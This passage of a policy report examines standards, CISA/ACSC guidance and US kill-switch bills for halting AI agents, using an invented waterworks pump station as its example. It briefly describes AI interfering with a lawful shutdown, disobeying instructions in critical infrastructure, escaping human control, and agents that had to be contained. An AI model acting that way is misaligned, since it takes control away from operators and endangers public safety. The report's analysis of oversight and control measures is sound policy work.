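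On the second question, the report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first class. The second needs additional methods to make up for what cannot be shown under those standards, and no adequate set of methods is known for the third. A small fixed model with a few inputs might qualify for the first class. A large language model that controls a safety trip would be very hard to place in either of the first two.

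The successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a technical specification with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. A technical specification ranks above a technical report, because it can contain requirements, but below a full international standard. It would bind a utility only if a regulator or a contract required it.

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC noted that current international AI standards are mostly written for office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety certification that industrial plants require. The European standards they list concern cybersecurity rather than physical performance, such as whether a valve will close in time.

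### The December 2025 guidance on operational technology

National agencies from seven countries endorsed that guidance, which comes closest to describing what an operator should build. It is voluntary, according to its disclaimer.

The agencies advise operators to set thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI control, for example when the AI's output falls below a required level of performance or safety. They give no figures because the right values depend on the plant. The station might hand control to the PLC if the gate rejects three of the agent's commands in a day, or if the tank level differs from the agent's forecast by more than 20 m³. Such a threshold catches a slow decline in the agent's judgement that a watchdog would miss.

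Operators should also cover AI failures in their existing safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. This matters most when the AI is built into a product the plant already buys. The agencies suggest that the contract let the operator disable AI features, and that buyers ask whether the equipment works without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud.

The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because they can produce plausible but false answers. They also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. The invented station follows the first recommendation, because the float switch and the PLC make its safety decisions. It follows the second only loosely, since the agent starts the pump on its own. A utility following the guidance closely would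 limit the agent to advising or have an operator approve each filling.

### The May 2026 guidance on agents

The later guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners is also advisory, and so is the NCSC's interim advice on halting agents. The ACSC guidance was written for office systems and refers readers with industrial plants to the December document. It recommends that an uncertain agent stop by default and escalate the matter to a person.

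As with any halt, the stop at the station has to include the pump. The agent may also not recognise its own uncertainty. According to the same guidance, developers typically train language models to produce answers that people rate highly, rather than to identify questions beyond their knowledge. The trigger for escalation should therefore include something measured outside the model, such as a disagreement between two level gauges.

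The agencies want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. They recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that an organisation can roll back to known-good behaviour if the current version becomes unpredictable. Until the standards mature, they advise prioritising "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". Keeping a three-hour reserve in the station's tank would follow this advice.

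### Who would have to stop what under the kill-switch bills

The American bills deal mostly with the companies that develop AI models. The most detailed is the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would apply to a company that operates an AI system developed with more than $100 million of computing, offers that system to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could revise these definitions every year.

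Such a company would have to maintain the ability to:

- stop the model from producing output;
- end users' access;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

The company would have to report a serious incident within 15 days. If the department determined that one had occurred, it could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it had complied. An appeal would not suspend the order. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day, and other violations could cost $2 million a day.

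The serious incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. Another is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the AI pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, for instance by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure. An agent that ignored its operator at a single waterworks could therefore qualify, even if it caused no physical damage.

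Three other proposals would each either stop something different or not stop anything directly. The details come from WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

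| Bill | Who would act | What would stop | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large developers, on their own decision or under a federal order | A model, for one account or for everyone | In a House committee in late November |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers of advanced AI, who would decide when to use the switch | The developer's own system | Fast-track attempt blocked in the Senate on 16 September; a House bill of the same name followed on 24 September |
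| FRONTIER Act | Developers, on the commerce secretary's order | A company's AI development, if it poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Introduced in July; its sponsors were still revising it in November |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | NIST | Nothing directly; NIST would write guidelines for finding, tracking and controlling agents | Introduced on 15 September |

The AI Kill Switch Act would not cover the utility that runs the station, because the utility sells water, not access to a model. Of these bills, only the Stop Rogue AI Act addresses organisations that use agents, and it would give them guidelines. Montana's deleted clause went further than any of the bills on this point, because it would have required the plant's operator to be able to take back control.

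### Stopping a model everywhere and stopping one pump

If a developer obeys an order to switch off the model behind the station's agent while the pump is filling an almost full tank, the pump will keep running even though the switch worked. Only the utility's own equipment can then prevent an overflow. The same order would also halt the agent at all 50 of the utility's stations, along with every other customer's work.

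An operator's halt is narrower and faster than the federal order, and neither can replace the other. The halt stops one agent and one pump, and leaves the model available to everyone else. If the model itself is dangerous and thousands of other organisations are running it, the halt does not protect them. The federal order requires a formal finding and consultation with two other officials, which is far too slow for a 60-second fault.

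*Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the June order on Anthropic's two models covered only foreign nationals but cut off access broadly because the company could not verify nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, almost 19 days after it ended. A utility that relied on either model would have needed a fallback for all of that time.

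The AI Kill Switch Act would partly reduce this problem by requiring developers to be able to suspend a single account. When writing the rules, the department would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require a way to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier model. The bill does not explicitly require it to consider these points for emergency orders, which need only be proportionate. The bill also does not guarantee users notice before the model stops.

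### The arguments for and against

Supporters see the switch as a minimum condition for selling a powerful product. *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, by MacKenzie, quotes Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation: "Advanced AI models should never be deployed without a reliable off switch." Senator John Kennedy, who sponsored the Senate bill, warned that AI able to improve itself might escape effective human control. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro that a legal requirement would let customers verify controls instead of trusting vendors' claims.

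Senator Rand Paul, who blocked Kennedy's bill, objected that a broad mandate could reach systems throughout the economy, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a delay. The thresholds in the House bill partly address Paul's objection, since a doctor's software supplier would rarely meet them. But software that relied on a large developer's model would still stop working when that model was shut down.

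Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio makes that second point in ITPro's article, warning that a switch used too readily or without clear standards could itself cause disruption and economic harm. Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, another security firm, doubts that anyone could find every copy of an AI system in order to stop it. Her objection is weak for hosted models, since Anthropic disabled two of them for all customers within hours, but strong for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Congressman Ted Lieu, the House bill's sponsor, has said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. A utility running one on its own computers would therefore not be subject to a federal shutdown order under the bill, and would have to stop the agent itself.

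The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" from its emergency powers. The Hugging Face attack, which prompted much of the debate, began inside such a test, as Tom's Hardware and Broadband Breakfast point out, so the government could not have used those powers in that case. The exclusion would probably also cover the agents that the UK's AI Security Institute had to contain. A covered company would still have a duty to maintain an off switch.

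ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79 per cent had no tested means of shutting down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data-security products and the respondents were not specifically infrastructure operators, so the figure is only a rough guide for a waterworks. Still, it suggests that a shutdown switch at the developer would solve only part of the problem of stopping agents.

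Lieu wants Congress to pass his bill before the session ends in early January 2027, after which it would have to be reintroduced. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on advanced models, but considers the scope and timing uncertain under a divided government. According to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), President Trump prefers self-policing, and he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord in September.

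State law could fill some of the gap. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Because that wording concerns developers, a state could apparently still require, as Montana first proposed, that a waterworks be able to switch off its AI and keep the water running.
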